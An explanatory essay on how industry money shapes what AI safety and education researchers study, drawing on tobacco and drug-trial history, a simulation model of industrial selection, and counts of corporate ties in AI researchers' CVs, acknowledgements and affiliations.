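# Industry funding of AI safety and education research: its effect on what gets studied, and how that effect is measured

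## How money can change what researchers study

Industry funding of research means money, salaries, computing credits or data access that researchers receive from a company with a commercial interest in their subject. Drug makers have long paid for trials of their own drugs, and tobacco, sugar and food companies have all run research programmes. AI companies, and foundations whose wealth depends on them, now pay for a growing share of the research on AI safety (whether AI systems behave as people intend, and what harm they might do) and on education (whether AI products help students learn). Findings in both areas affect what the companies can sell and how strictly governments regulate them, so it matters whether the money changes what researchers study and report.

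It is hard to show that industry money changes what researchers study. Suppose academics with grants from AI companies write more about some topic than other academics do. The grants may have caused the interest, the companies may have funded people who already worked on the topic, or everyone may have reacted to the same event. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found company ties more common on some topics than on others, but because such a link fits all three explanations, it could not show that the money had redirected anyone.

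An **agenda effect** is a change in which questions researchers study that would not have happened without the funder. For example, a company's grants might lead a laboratory to study how students can write better prompts, when it would otherwise have studied what students forget. A **results effect** is a change in what studies report on a given question that would not have happened without the funder. For example, a laboratory might run the trial it had always planned but report a bigger benefit because the company is paying.

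An agenda effect can arise in two ways. Under **redirection**, a researcher changes topic or method because of the funding on offer. Under **selection**, the funder picks researchers who already work on topics or with methods it likes, so that they become more numerous and productive. Interviews can uncover redirection, since a researcher may admit to changing course for a grant, but they are less useful for detecting selection because the researchers chosen did not change their work. Most rules in this area cover **conflicts of interest**, situations in which a researcher's financial or professional interest could bias their judgement, whether or not it does. Because these rules apply to one person at a time, they can miss selection, which changes the make-up of a whole field.

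Measuring either effect also requires knowing what would have happened without the funder. Researchers can't observe that, so they have to approximate it, for instance by comparing people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly lost one.

### Forms of funding and points of control

A grant usually pays for a project the researcher has described in advance. An **unrestricted gift** to a researcher or laboratory comes with no contract on topic, deliverables or publication. A fellowship supports a person, often a student. Computing credits let researchers use a company's machines for free, and data access lets them use records the company would otherwise keep private. Conference sponsorship pays for the meetings where researchers in a field decide what counts as good work.

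The form says less about a company's influence than one might expect. An unrestricted gift sounds harmless, yet the company still chose who got it. It is more useful to ask who holds control at five points:

1. **Who sets the question.** In the tobacco industry, lawyers often did. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, describes law firms that selected and paid for projects on genetic factors in lung disease and on the health effects of stress and low-protein diets, all of which drew attention away from smoking.
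2. **Who picks the recipients.** A company can leave every question to the researchers and still decide whose questions get money.
3. **Who holds the data or the model.** Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, compare the position of technology companies to a world in which only oil and gas firms had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.
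4. **Who can delay or edit publication.** Scientists employed by technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, as the same article points out. At the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, the legal department controlled who saw internal scientific reports.
5. **Who learns of the tie.** Journals ask authors to declare links to companies within a set number of years. A **disclosable tie** is a link (funding, employment or joint work) recent enough to fall under a journal's rule. Readers learn of it only if the author complies.

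### How a company can bias a field of honest researchers

Funders can change what gets studied just by choosing which researchers to fund. The philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) argue this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using a medical disaster and a mathematical model.

The disaster involved drugs for arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. Most heart attacks began with an arrhythmia, so it seemed plausible that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged drugs by whether the arrhythmia went away, which took days or weeks to determine,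 while studying survival took years and cost far more.

Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers convened a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate arrhythmia drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker called measuring cardiac death "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended, but none were chosen as speakers. Over the early 1980s, arrhythmia suppression became the standard measure of whether the drugs worked, even among researchers without company money. Winkle meanwhile found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply raised patients' odds of dying. By one estimate that Holman and Bruner cite, they had caused tens of thousands of deaths, if not hundreds of thousands.

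In 1986 Morganroth advocated the same method he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. The companies chose him for views he already held. Because the method was quick and cheap, it might have taken over cardiology even without industry funding, and the history alone can't rule that out. The model is useful here because it can be run with and without that funding.

The model builds on earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty researchers compare option A, leaving patients untreated, which succeeds 50% of the time, with option B, giving them the drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, each researcher runs trials of whichever option they believe is better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, following Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

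Holman and Bruner add three features of real research communities:

- **Output varies.** Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials per round.
- **Methods vary.** Two people testing the same drug may count different things as success. Each researcher therefore has a personal success rate for each option, drawn from a normal distribution around the true rate. The variance of that distribution, σ², measures how much methods differ across the field.
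- **People come and go.** In any round there is a 2% chance that a researcher leaves. The replacement copies the methods of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying any given one is that person's output divided by everyone's total output. Productive researchers train more successors.

The company then enters the model and funds any researcher whose success rate for the drug exceeds the true rate by more than a threshold T. With T at 0.03, anyone whose method makes the drug succeed more than 48% of the time qualifies. Funding adds F trials per round to the researcher's output but doesn't directly change anyone's method or beliefs. The extra trials influence colleagues' beliefs, and the extra output leads more newcomers to copy the method.

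In the simulations, a small company subsidy (F = 20) made the field clearly less likely to settle on the better option, and a large one (F = 100) reduced the likelihood further. If σ² is zero, all researchers use the same method, so the company cannot select among them by method and its money has no such effect. Differences in method also reduced the likelihood without a company, since some methods favour the worse option by chance, so the effect of funding is the further drop when the company's money is added.

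Holman and Bruner added to their model a public funder, based on the US National Science Foundation, that supported every researcher who ran more than 75 trials per round. This made things worse, because company-funded researchers reached that threshold more easily and then received money from both sources. The field did considerably better when the public funder did not count company-funded trials.

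Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that this company sees each researcher's success rate from the start, which no real sponsor could. They also ask how a public funder could find out which work to leave out, given how patchy disclosure is. In their own model, the company has to learn which of 100 scientists to fund over 400 rounds. It keeps a running score for each scientist it funds, which goes up after a convenient result and down after an inconvenient one. It makes half of its choices at random so that it keeps trying different scientists. They had expected the bias to weaken, but the company could still block agreement on the truth, and it did so more easily the more the scientists' methods differed. Adding a second funder that gave money at random made it harder for the company to block agreement.

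This version favours the company in another way, because only scientists with funding run studies. When the company is the sole funder, all new evidence comes from scientists it funds, which is rarely true of a real field. Neither pair of researchers fitted their model to data from a real discipline. The models therefore show that selection alone can bias a field of honest scientists, but not how large the bias is in cardiology, let alone in AI research.

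### A worked example with invented numbers

A small example with made-up numbers illustrates the mechanism. A company sells a homework tutor that raises scores on a quiz in the same week but not on an exam at the end of the year. Ten researchers study whether the tutor helps. Four use the quiz and find a benefit, while six use the exam and find none, and all of them report their results honestly. Each researcher writes two papers per round.

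The company now funds everyone who uses the quiz. They use the money to hire assistants and take on students, and each writes six papers per round instead of two. After every round, one quiz researcher and two exam researchers retire. Three students take their places, split between the two methods in proportion to how many of that round's papers used each one, rounded to whole people.

| Round | Researchers with funding in play (quiz / exam) | Papers with funding (quiz / exam) | Papers without funding (quiz / exam) |
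|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 6 | 24 / 12 | 8 / 12 |
| 2 | 5 / 5 | 30 / 10 | 8 / 12 |
| 3 | 6 / 4 | 36 / 8 | 8 / 12 |
| Total | | 90 / 30 | 24 / 36 |

Without the company, 40% of the papers report that the tutor helps, and the field stays at four quiz researchers and six exam researchers. With the company, 75% of the papers report that it helps. The extra output alone would have raised the share to 67%, and the students account for the rest. The students matter more later, because after the third round's retirements the field has seven quiz researchers and three exam researchers. If the company stops paying at that point and everyone goes back to writing two papers each, 70% of new papers will still report a benefit.

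The company's money changed how many people asked about quizzes and how many asked about exams, but it didn't change anyone's answer to the question they asked. An outsider comparing papers with and without company money would still seem to find a very large results effect, because every funded paper is favourable and none of the others are. Whether to call this an agenda effect or a results effect depends on how narrowly the question is defined. Findings on whether the tutor raises quiz scores are the same whoever pays, but the literature on whether the tutor helps has gone from mostly no to mostly yes.

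### What research on medicine and tobacco established

Medicine has by far the best evidence on how funding relates to results. Most clinical trial reports name their funder, and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to compare, so researchers can sort them by sponsor and count favourable outcomes. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers of this kind. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts more than 8,000 trials in the review. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of industry-sponsored studies did.

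Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, so sloppy work doesn't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the usual checks miss an industry bias. Their evidence was of moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions, and on harms they had only four papers and an interval too wide to conclude much from (0.64 to 2.93). Part of the gap could also arise without bias, since companies presumably pay to test drugs they have reason to believe in.

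Some of the bias probably enters through study design. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can't show that a rival company's drug works better. The choice of statistical threshold can also introduce bias. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues note that Meta accepted a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of its platform's benefits for well-being. In its joint research with academics on the 2020 US election, a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform had a p-value of 0.015, but lost significance after a correction for testing many outcomes. Such corrections are good practice, so I wouldn't read much into the strict standard by itself, but its contrast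 with the lenient one is worrying.

Among more recent trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor more often when industry was the only funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The gap is far wider in e-cigarette research. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of studies with tobacco funding. A gap this large suggests that the two groups may often have been studying different things, as in the example of the quiz and the exam.

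The main source on research agendas is a scoping review (a survey of what research exists on a subject) by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, which the University of Sydney (2018) summarised. They found 36 articles across many fields. Nineteen of these compared topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour research on products and activities that a company can sell. Fabbri told Research Career, in *Research risked by corporate distortion*, that food companies tend to fund work on single nutrients rather than whole diets. In an earlier study, her group counted projects sponsored by the food industry and found that 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food.

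All nineteen comparisons looked at a single point in time, so they show that industry's research portfolio differs from everyone else's but can't show whether anyone changed direction. Another ten articles in the review relied on surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence priorities. The remaining seven used companies' internal documents, which come closest to showing intent.

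The richest documents come from the tobacco industry. In 1954 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the public relations executive John W. Hill. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill had persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. They had a model in the research body that the sugar industry founded in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director. Bero quotes the notes of a 1988 industry meeting in London about a plan for teams of scientists around the world, whose work on second-hand smoke was "to keep the controversy alive".

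The tobacco evidence of an agenda effect is about as clear as such evidence gets, and it exists only because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over millions of pages. Bero points out that most other industries' internal documents have never been released in this way. Tobacco is also an extreme case, because executives knew that their product killed people and lawyers chose the studies. I'd be wary of assuming that a company that hands out computing credits has similar motives. But even a sponsor who sincerely prefers quick, practical studies will affect which studies get done.

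### The case for industry money

The best argument for industry funding is that it pays for work nobody else would pay for. A month after Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, two of its universities announced research chairs with money from cannabis companies. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists their topics, which included the genetics of growing the plant in cold climates and the possible role of cannabis in the opioid overdose crisis. Public funders might eventually have funded these topics. The argument is stronger in technology research, because some experiments are possible only inside a company's own product.

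By the definition above, work that exists only because a company paid for it is an agenda effect, whether or not it does harm. The harm depends largely on whether the money adds research or displaces it. In the first round of the worked example, the exam researchers write as many papers as they would have anyway, and the public gets extra quiz studies for free. The harm comes when readers take the quiz studies as the answer to the broader question, and when students who might have run exam studies learn the other method.

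Defenders of industry scientists also find the suspicion insulting. Holman and Bruner quote three of them, who argue that people in industry, government and universities come from the same institutions and often the same laboratories, so distrusting them by affiliation is "completely irrational". Holman and Bruner can accept nearly all of this, because the mechanism they describe works even when every researcher has perfect integrity. The history of the heart drugs also partly supports the defenders, since many researchers with industry funding took leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger.

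The evidence on university research as a whole is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some studies found that work with companies skewed academic agendas towards private needs, while others found no significant skew. Many of these studies relied on asking researchers, who may not notice what shapes their choices. *The 'snowball effect'*, on the careers of people who took alcohol industry money early on, notes that little research exists on how scientists decide whether to seek such funding. Without that research, it is hard to know how many funded scientists would otherwise have worked on something else.

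## Corporate funding traced through CVs and acknowledgements in AI research

Complete records of who pays whom are rarely public, so researchers use CVs and the acknowledgements in papers to estimate how many AI researchers receive company money. A CV lists the grants, fellowships and jobs a person has had over a career, while acknowledgements name the funders of one piece of work. By the broadest CV count, 84% of the computer science professors with usable records at four leading universities have a tie to a large technology company. Judging by acknowledgements, companies fund about 10% of papers at leading AI conferences.

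### Professors' CVs

The CV count comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020; final version 2021), which examined the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research faculty in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Mohamed Abdalla was then a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla was at Harvard Medical School. The count is now out of date, since it predates ChatGPT and its list of companies doesn't include Anthropic, which started in 2021.

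The list has 14 companies, which the brothers call "Big Tech". Nine are large American firms: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Uber and the chip makers Intel and Nvidia. Samsung, Alibaba and Huawei are Asian, and the last two, OpenAI and Element AI, specialise in AI. The brothers chose the companies through discussions and a vote that included people outside the project. They left out doubtful cases such as Oracle, Sony and Netflix, and adding these could only have raised the number of ties.

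They asked three things about each professor:

- Had the professor ever won a grant or award from one of these companies?
- Had one of them ever paid for any part of the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral training?
- Had the professor ever worked for one, including as a consultant, visiting researcher or intern?

A yes to the first question counts as direct funding, and a yes to any of the three counts as a tie. If a professor's website had too little information, the brothers recorded the answer as unknown, and the percentages below leave out those answers. They also identified everyone who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

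| Group | Faculty | Direct funding | Any tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Faculty working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Faculty with an AI ethics paper | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Whether they received direct company funding is unknown for 118 of the 267 professors. The true share is therefore between 29%, if none of those 118 ever had a company grant, and 73%, if all of them did. The known cases probably overrepresent professors with company grants, because a single award is enough to confirm funding, while ruling it out takes a fairly complete CV.

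"Any tie" is also a very broad category, in which an internship from fifteen years ago counts as much as a current grant. Mohamed Abdalla has a tie by this definition because he interned at Google in 2017. His disillusionment with the company began with that internship, according to *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021). The brothers think that repeated, pleasant exposure to the companies' view of ethics makes researchers more likely to adopt it, but they don't suggest that an old fellowship consciously biases anyone.

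Their most quoted claim is that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", and can therefore be steered. But having once won a grant doesn't show that someone is looking for one now. The share among all AI faculty is also 58%, so the ethics faculty don't stand out. On the broader definition their share is higher, at 97% against 88%, but in a group of 33 that gap is about three people. The simplest reading is that technology companies fund AI researchers, some of whom also write about ethics. The brothers name the companies' general interest in AI as a possible confounder.

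They also did a smaller count of commentary in *Nature* and *Science*. Of 17 pieces on the social impact of AI by academics or industry researchers, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies.

Other people have repeated these numbers without their qualifications. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that 84% of computer science professors receive industry funding. That figure includes people whose only link to industry was an old internship. It also covers just four elite departments, which the brothers who compiled it warned can't represent academia as a whole.

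### The comparison with tobacco

The project's name refers to Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's covert effort to recruit scientists who would cast doubt on the harms of second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla used the history of tobacco to identify four reasons for an industry to fund universities: to look socially responsible, to gain influence over university events and decisions, to influence scientists' research questions, and to find sympathetic academics it can use. They then looked for examples of each in the technology industry.

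"The Grey Hoodie Project" compares the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016, to the tobacco industry's research council as a way to improve the companies' public image. The human rights group Access Now later left the partnership because it had seen no sign that it changed the companies' attitudes. To study industry influence on events, the paper looks at ethics workshops held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Only one had no organiser with a present or recent Big Tech affiliation, and its speakers and organisers came from finance, including four heads of AI at big banks. The paper cites leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" as evidence of influence on research questions. It also discusses how industry finds sympathetic academics, noting that Eric Schmidt,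 formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

Some researchers welcomed the comparison, while Williams reports that academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". The brothers concede that they can't prove intent, since the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through lawsuits, but they argue that industry money distorts research whether or not anyone means it to. They accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to trace than a death from smoking. They also accept that critics often need a company's cooperation to study its systems, so even good critical work can require a tie to the company.

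The brothers chose the tobacco comparison partly for its emotional force. Early readers had insisted that peer review would catch any bias, and they engaged more seriously once the brothers asked whether peer review had been enough in public health. The comparison may be persuasive, but its emotional force makes it weaker as evidence. A company that funded excellent research with no ulterior motive would also improve its image, sponsor conferences and get to know friendly academics. The leaked Google documents are stronger evidence, but they concern the company's own employees, and applying them to grants for outsiders is the brothers' conjecture.

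Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, raised a different objection in a comment under the Princeton CITP post. He saw no evidence that companies control the research agenda, and suggested that academics may instead be setting the agenda inside companies, because companies have hired so many professors. He added that universities, governments and companies largely agree on which technical problems matter, such as making systems more robust and easier to explain. He made an exception for questions about who gains and loses power through AI, where he wanted steady public funding as a counterweight. CVs can't settle this dispute because they show that a professor worked at a company but not who influenced whom.

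The computer scientist Rediet Abebe argued the opposing case in a panel discussion covered in VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. Abebe said that one person might keep funding and research apart, but if many people take money from the same source, the community will shift towards work that serves that source. Holman and Bruner's model of drug research produces a similar shift.

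The comparison is still in use. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reprints the brothers' chart of faculty ties in arguing that governments shouldn't wait for more evidence before regulating AI, since companies help produce that evidence.

### Acknowledgements in 49,811 papers

Acknowledgements link funding to a particular paper, and software can process thousands of them. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used them to classify 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences in general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing and web search. They took the data from Scopus, a publication database that extracts funders' names from the text of papers.

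Scopus gave them 78,333 funder names, covering the conference papers and other papers up to two citation steps away. They sorted the names as follows:

1. One person checked the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times and marked a funder as corporate if it was neither public nor non-profit. This produced 382 corporate names.
2. They merged variants, such as "AWS" and "Amazon Research", which left 216 companies.
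3. Software compared the remaining 74,000 or so names with those 216 and accepted any match of at least 90% similarity. This added 2,754 names, for a total of 3,136.

One person checked only 5% of the names by hand, but these accounted for 74% of all funding mentions, so most of the sorting depends on that person's judgement. The method is weakest for small companies, because the software could not recognise a firm that appeared fewer than ten times and whose name didn't resemble one of the 216 names. Although the title mentions Big Tech, the category includes companies of any size.

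The industry share for a given year is the fraction of all papers at the ten conferences that had a corporate funder. (The paper's formula instead adds up the shares of the five fields, which would give 50% if each were 10%, but the reported results fit the simple fraction.) The share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded about 51%, while the rest named no funder.

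Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that the fall after 2020 reflects companies publishing on their own websites and preprint servers instead of at conferences. That would explain fewer papers by company employees, but it less obviously explains fewer acknowledgements of company funding by outside academics. The share would also drop if the number of papers without company money grew faster.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a partial substitute for later years in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, which covers papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. They could identify the type of funder for 998 papers, of which 291 (29%) had company funding and 848 (85%) had government funding. The closest equivalent in the older data is the 16% industry share among papers that name any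 funder.

This is weak evidence of a near doubling. The companies sell foundation models, so their money was always likely to be more common in research on them. Only about 15% of the papers had an identifiable funder. Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract the details, and it may have missed some funders. In a test on 312 papers, human readers found that 172 reported the number of processors used, while the model found the number in 116.

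### Whether company money goes with more citations

Gnewuch and colleagues' main finding is that 12% of industry-funded papers are highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Each share is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers in the group have at least h citations each.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | h-index ÷ papers |
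|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 11.9% |
| Other funder | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 3.5% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 1.9% |

This is a poor way to compare groups, because each has a different citation threshold. A paper needs 570 citations to count as highly cited if a company funded it, 893 if another funder did, and 380 if it had no funding.

The ratio also tends to shrink as a group grows. Suppose the share of papers with at least *c* citations is 10/*c*. Among 1,000 papers, 100 have at least 100 citations, so 10% count as highly cited. Among 4,000 papers with the same citation pattern, 200 have at least 200 citations, so only 5% count. The group with other funders is about five times as large as the industry-funded group. If real citations followed this pattern, the difference in size alone would lower the ratio from 12% to about 5%, close to the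 reported 4%.

The medians don't have this problem, and the median industry-funded paper still has about twice as many citations as the median paper with another funder. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also finds a gap by employer, with company papers on generative AI averaging 78 citations and academic papers 22.

None of this shows that the money caused the citations. Companies may pick researchers who are already well known, and some of the papers introduce tools that everyone then has to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch library. Funding type also explains very little of the variation in citation counts. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and read it as 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

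They also introduce a measure of their own, the Citation Preference Ratio, which compares the citations a group receives with the number it would receive if citations were spread evenly over papers:

CPR = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

If industry-funded papers make up 10% of all papers and receive 12% of citations, their ratio is 1.2. The ratio for industry-funded work passed 1 by 2021 and kept rising. It corrects for the number of papers in a group, but not for their age, topic or authors. Oddly, unfunded papers had a higher ratio than industry-funded ones until 2022, despite having by far the fewest citations in the table. This may be because the ratio includes older classics with no funder on record, which would make it difficult to interpret.

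### Insularity and recency

Gnewuch and colleagues claim in their title that industry-funded papers are more insular, meaning that they mostly draw on each other. To test this, they take the share of industry-funded papers' citations that go to other industry-funded papers and subtract the average of that share across all three funding groups. The difference is 2 percentage points, but it is 3 points when the industry-funded group is compared with the average of only the other two.

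The same calculation for the other groups undermines the title. Papers with other funders and unfunded papers both favour their own group more strongly than industry-funded papers do, so industry-funded research is the least insular of the three by the study's own measure.

It is also doubtful that industry-funded research is becoming more insular, because the share of references going to such research rose at a similar rate in other papers. By 2022, about 15% of the references in an average industry-funded paper were to other industry-funded work, up 41% from 2018. Over the same period, the share rose by 44% in papers with other funders and by 39% in unfunded papers.

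The recency claim is better supported, but the difference is tiny. The average age of a cited paper is 4.79 years for industry-funded work, 4.92 for work with other funders and 5.08 for unfunded work. Industry-funded work therefore cites papers about seven weeks newer than work with other funders does, which in turn cites papers about eight weeks newer than unfunded work does. With this many papers, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between fields are a more likely explanation, since language processing and computer vision account for well over half of the industry-funded papers, and language processing in particular changed quickly in those years.

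The study's closest measure of research agendas is the subjects that papers cite. Industry-funded papers direct 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funders and 72% for unfunded papers. The four main fields are the same in all three groups, though papers with other funders lean somewhat more towards theory. If company money was shifting AI research towards different subjects, the shift was still small by 2022, at least at the level of whole fields. This measure would not detect a shift from one question to another within language processing.

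### Money and ties that acknowledgements miss

Gnewuch and colleagues left NeurIPS out of their ten conferences because they couldn't match it in their version of Scopus, and replaced it with a smaller machine learning conference. This is a serious gap, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. Scopus also makes mistakes in extracting funders, and authors sometimes forget to name them. A gift to a laboratory or free computing credits can support many papers without being mentioned in any of them, so Gnewuch and colleagues treat their totals as a lower bound.

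Conference sponsorship doesn't appear in acknowledgements either. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) documents 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at 168 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. According to the Princeton CITP post, a company that gave at least $50,000 to a 2021 conference on human-computer interaction could expect 34 benefits. The National Science Foundation, the only non-corporate body among the major sponsors, typically gave between $15,000 and $25,000. Dietterich replied that the conferences he had worked with covered their core costs from registration fees and used company money for extras such as student travel. If that is typical, a conference might lose some of these extras if a sponsor withdrew, but it could still run.

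Counting papers with authors who work for companies gives a much higher figure than counting papers with company funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, classified the affiliations on 58,687 language-processing papers by searching for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". They found at least one industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of the papers. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 32% at ACL and 35% at EMNLP, the two main conferences. Gnewuch and colleagues, who used the same two conferences for their language-processing category, found company funding on 11% of papers from 2018 to 2022.

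Bosten and Kleinberg treat every one of these affiliations as a conflict of interest, though they stress that having a conflict doesn't mean acting on it. They apply this definition regardless of a paper's topic, so a Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar counts as much as one that evaluates a Google product. About nine in ten of the industry papers are collaborations with authors from outside industry. The organisation behind these conferences doesn't require authors to declare conflicts, so readers have to infer them from the affiliations.

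Research on language technology for education has fewer company ties by both measures. *Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 204 papers from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 20 acknowledged support from industry and 80 from government bodies, and 30 had authors at companies. Few disclosed or discussed a possible conflict of interest.

Gaudeau and colleagues also sorted the papers by task. Automated grading and grammar correction made up 86 of the 204, and the reviewers point out that testing organisations and education companies can profit directly from such tools. Teachers were among the beneficiaries in only a third of the papers. Commercial interests could explain this pattern, but so could the ease of publishing on automated grading, which researchers have studied for decades and which has standard datasets. The review doesn't compare the topics of papers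 with and without company ties, which would help to separate the two explanations.

### From citations to agendas

Citations show which work other researchers use, but a company could fund a field's most-cited papers without changing what anyone studies. In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, Chow and Poon, two undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong, try to separate attention from influence on a field's direction. They examined 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 and sorted them by whether the authors worked in universities, companies or both.

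They measured visibility by the citations a paper received in its first five years, and influence on direction by the disruption index. A paper scores as disruptive if the later papers that cite it mostly don't cite the older work in its reference list, because it seems to have replaced that work. It scores as consolidating if they cite both.

After statistical adjustment, 19.3% of company papers reached the top tenth for citations in their year, compared with 15.4% of joint papers and 9.4% of purely academic ones. Academic papers did better on disruption, though the gap was much smaller, with 10.3% reaching the top tenth compared with 7.8% of both company and joint papers. Chow and Poon caution that the disruption index doesn't measure quality or novelty, and that their results are associations. Some of the 2021 papers also had less than five years to collect citations. Still, the results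 are a reason not to treat the citation advantage of industry work as proof that companies decide where AI research goes next.

Interviews can get closer to that question because they can reveal why someone chose a topic. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in six university AI networks, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia, between May 2022 and March 2023. Some participants said they had adjusted their research agendas to fit companies' interests, which none of the counts can show. Berman and colleagues don't say how many, and they recruited partly through participants' contacts, so the interviews establish that redirection happens but not how common it is.

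Academics also faced pressure from sources other than companies. One humanities scholar, speaking of funding in general, described a pragmatic choice to "shape a research agenda that could get funded". Universities and national funders reward work with outside partners, and academics on insecure contracts may need a job in industry later. A researcher who changes topic to win a government grant that favours industry partners has responded to companies' interests, but the paper may acknowledge only the government.

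The participants who had adjusted their agendas also changed how they described their work. They saw a risk that industry influence would stifle promising research, so they argued against narrow definitions of AI and presented their projects as closer to what companies wanted. One academic described humanities researchers "rebranding themselves" as specialists in AI ethics because a little money had become available in that field. A count of AI ethics researchers would include them as new to the field, even if they were still studying the same things.

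## Undisclosed company ties in social media research

Social media research is a useful comparison for AI safety because researchers in both fields depend on companies for data about the products they study. Social media research has also had a systematic search for ties that authors leave out, which AI safety so far lacks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records for links between four technology companies and the people who wrote, edited and reviewed 295 papers in leading journals. Only 20% of the papers mentioned a company link, but the search found that 49% had at least one author with such a link.

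### How the search worked

1. **Choosing the papers.** The researchers searched OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, for articles that mention social media or a major platform in the title or abstract. They covered *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then linked articles that cite the same earlier work and kept the core of that network, which left 295 articles by 1,210 authors.
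2. **Looking up the authors.** For each author, they recorded every year in which the person worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or published with one of their employees. Besides OpenAlex, they used the companies' own announcements of grants and fellowships.
3. **Checking the ties.** They confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand in a source other than OpenAlex.
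4. **Applying the journal's rule.** A tie counted only if it fell within the period for which the journal requires disclosure: three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. A grant that ended four and a half years before publication would therefore count only at *Science*.

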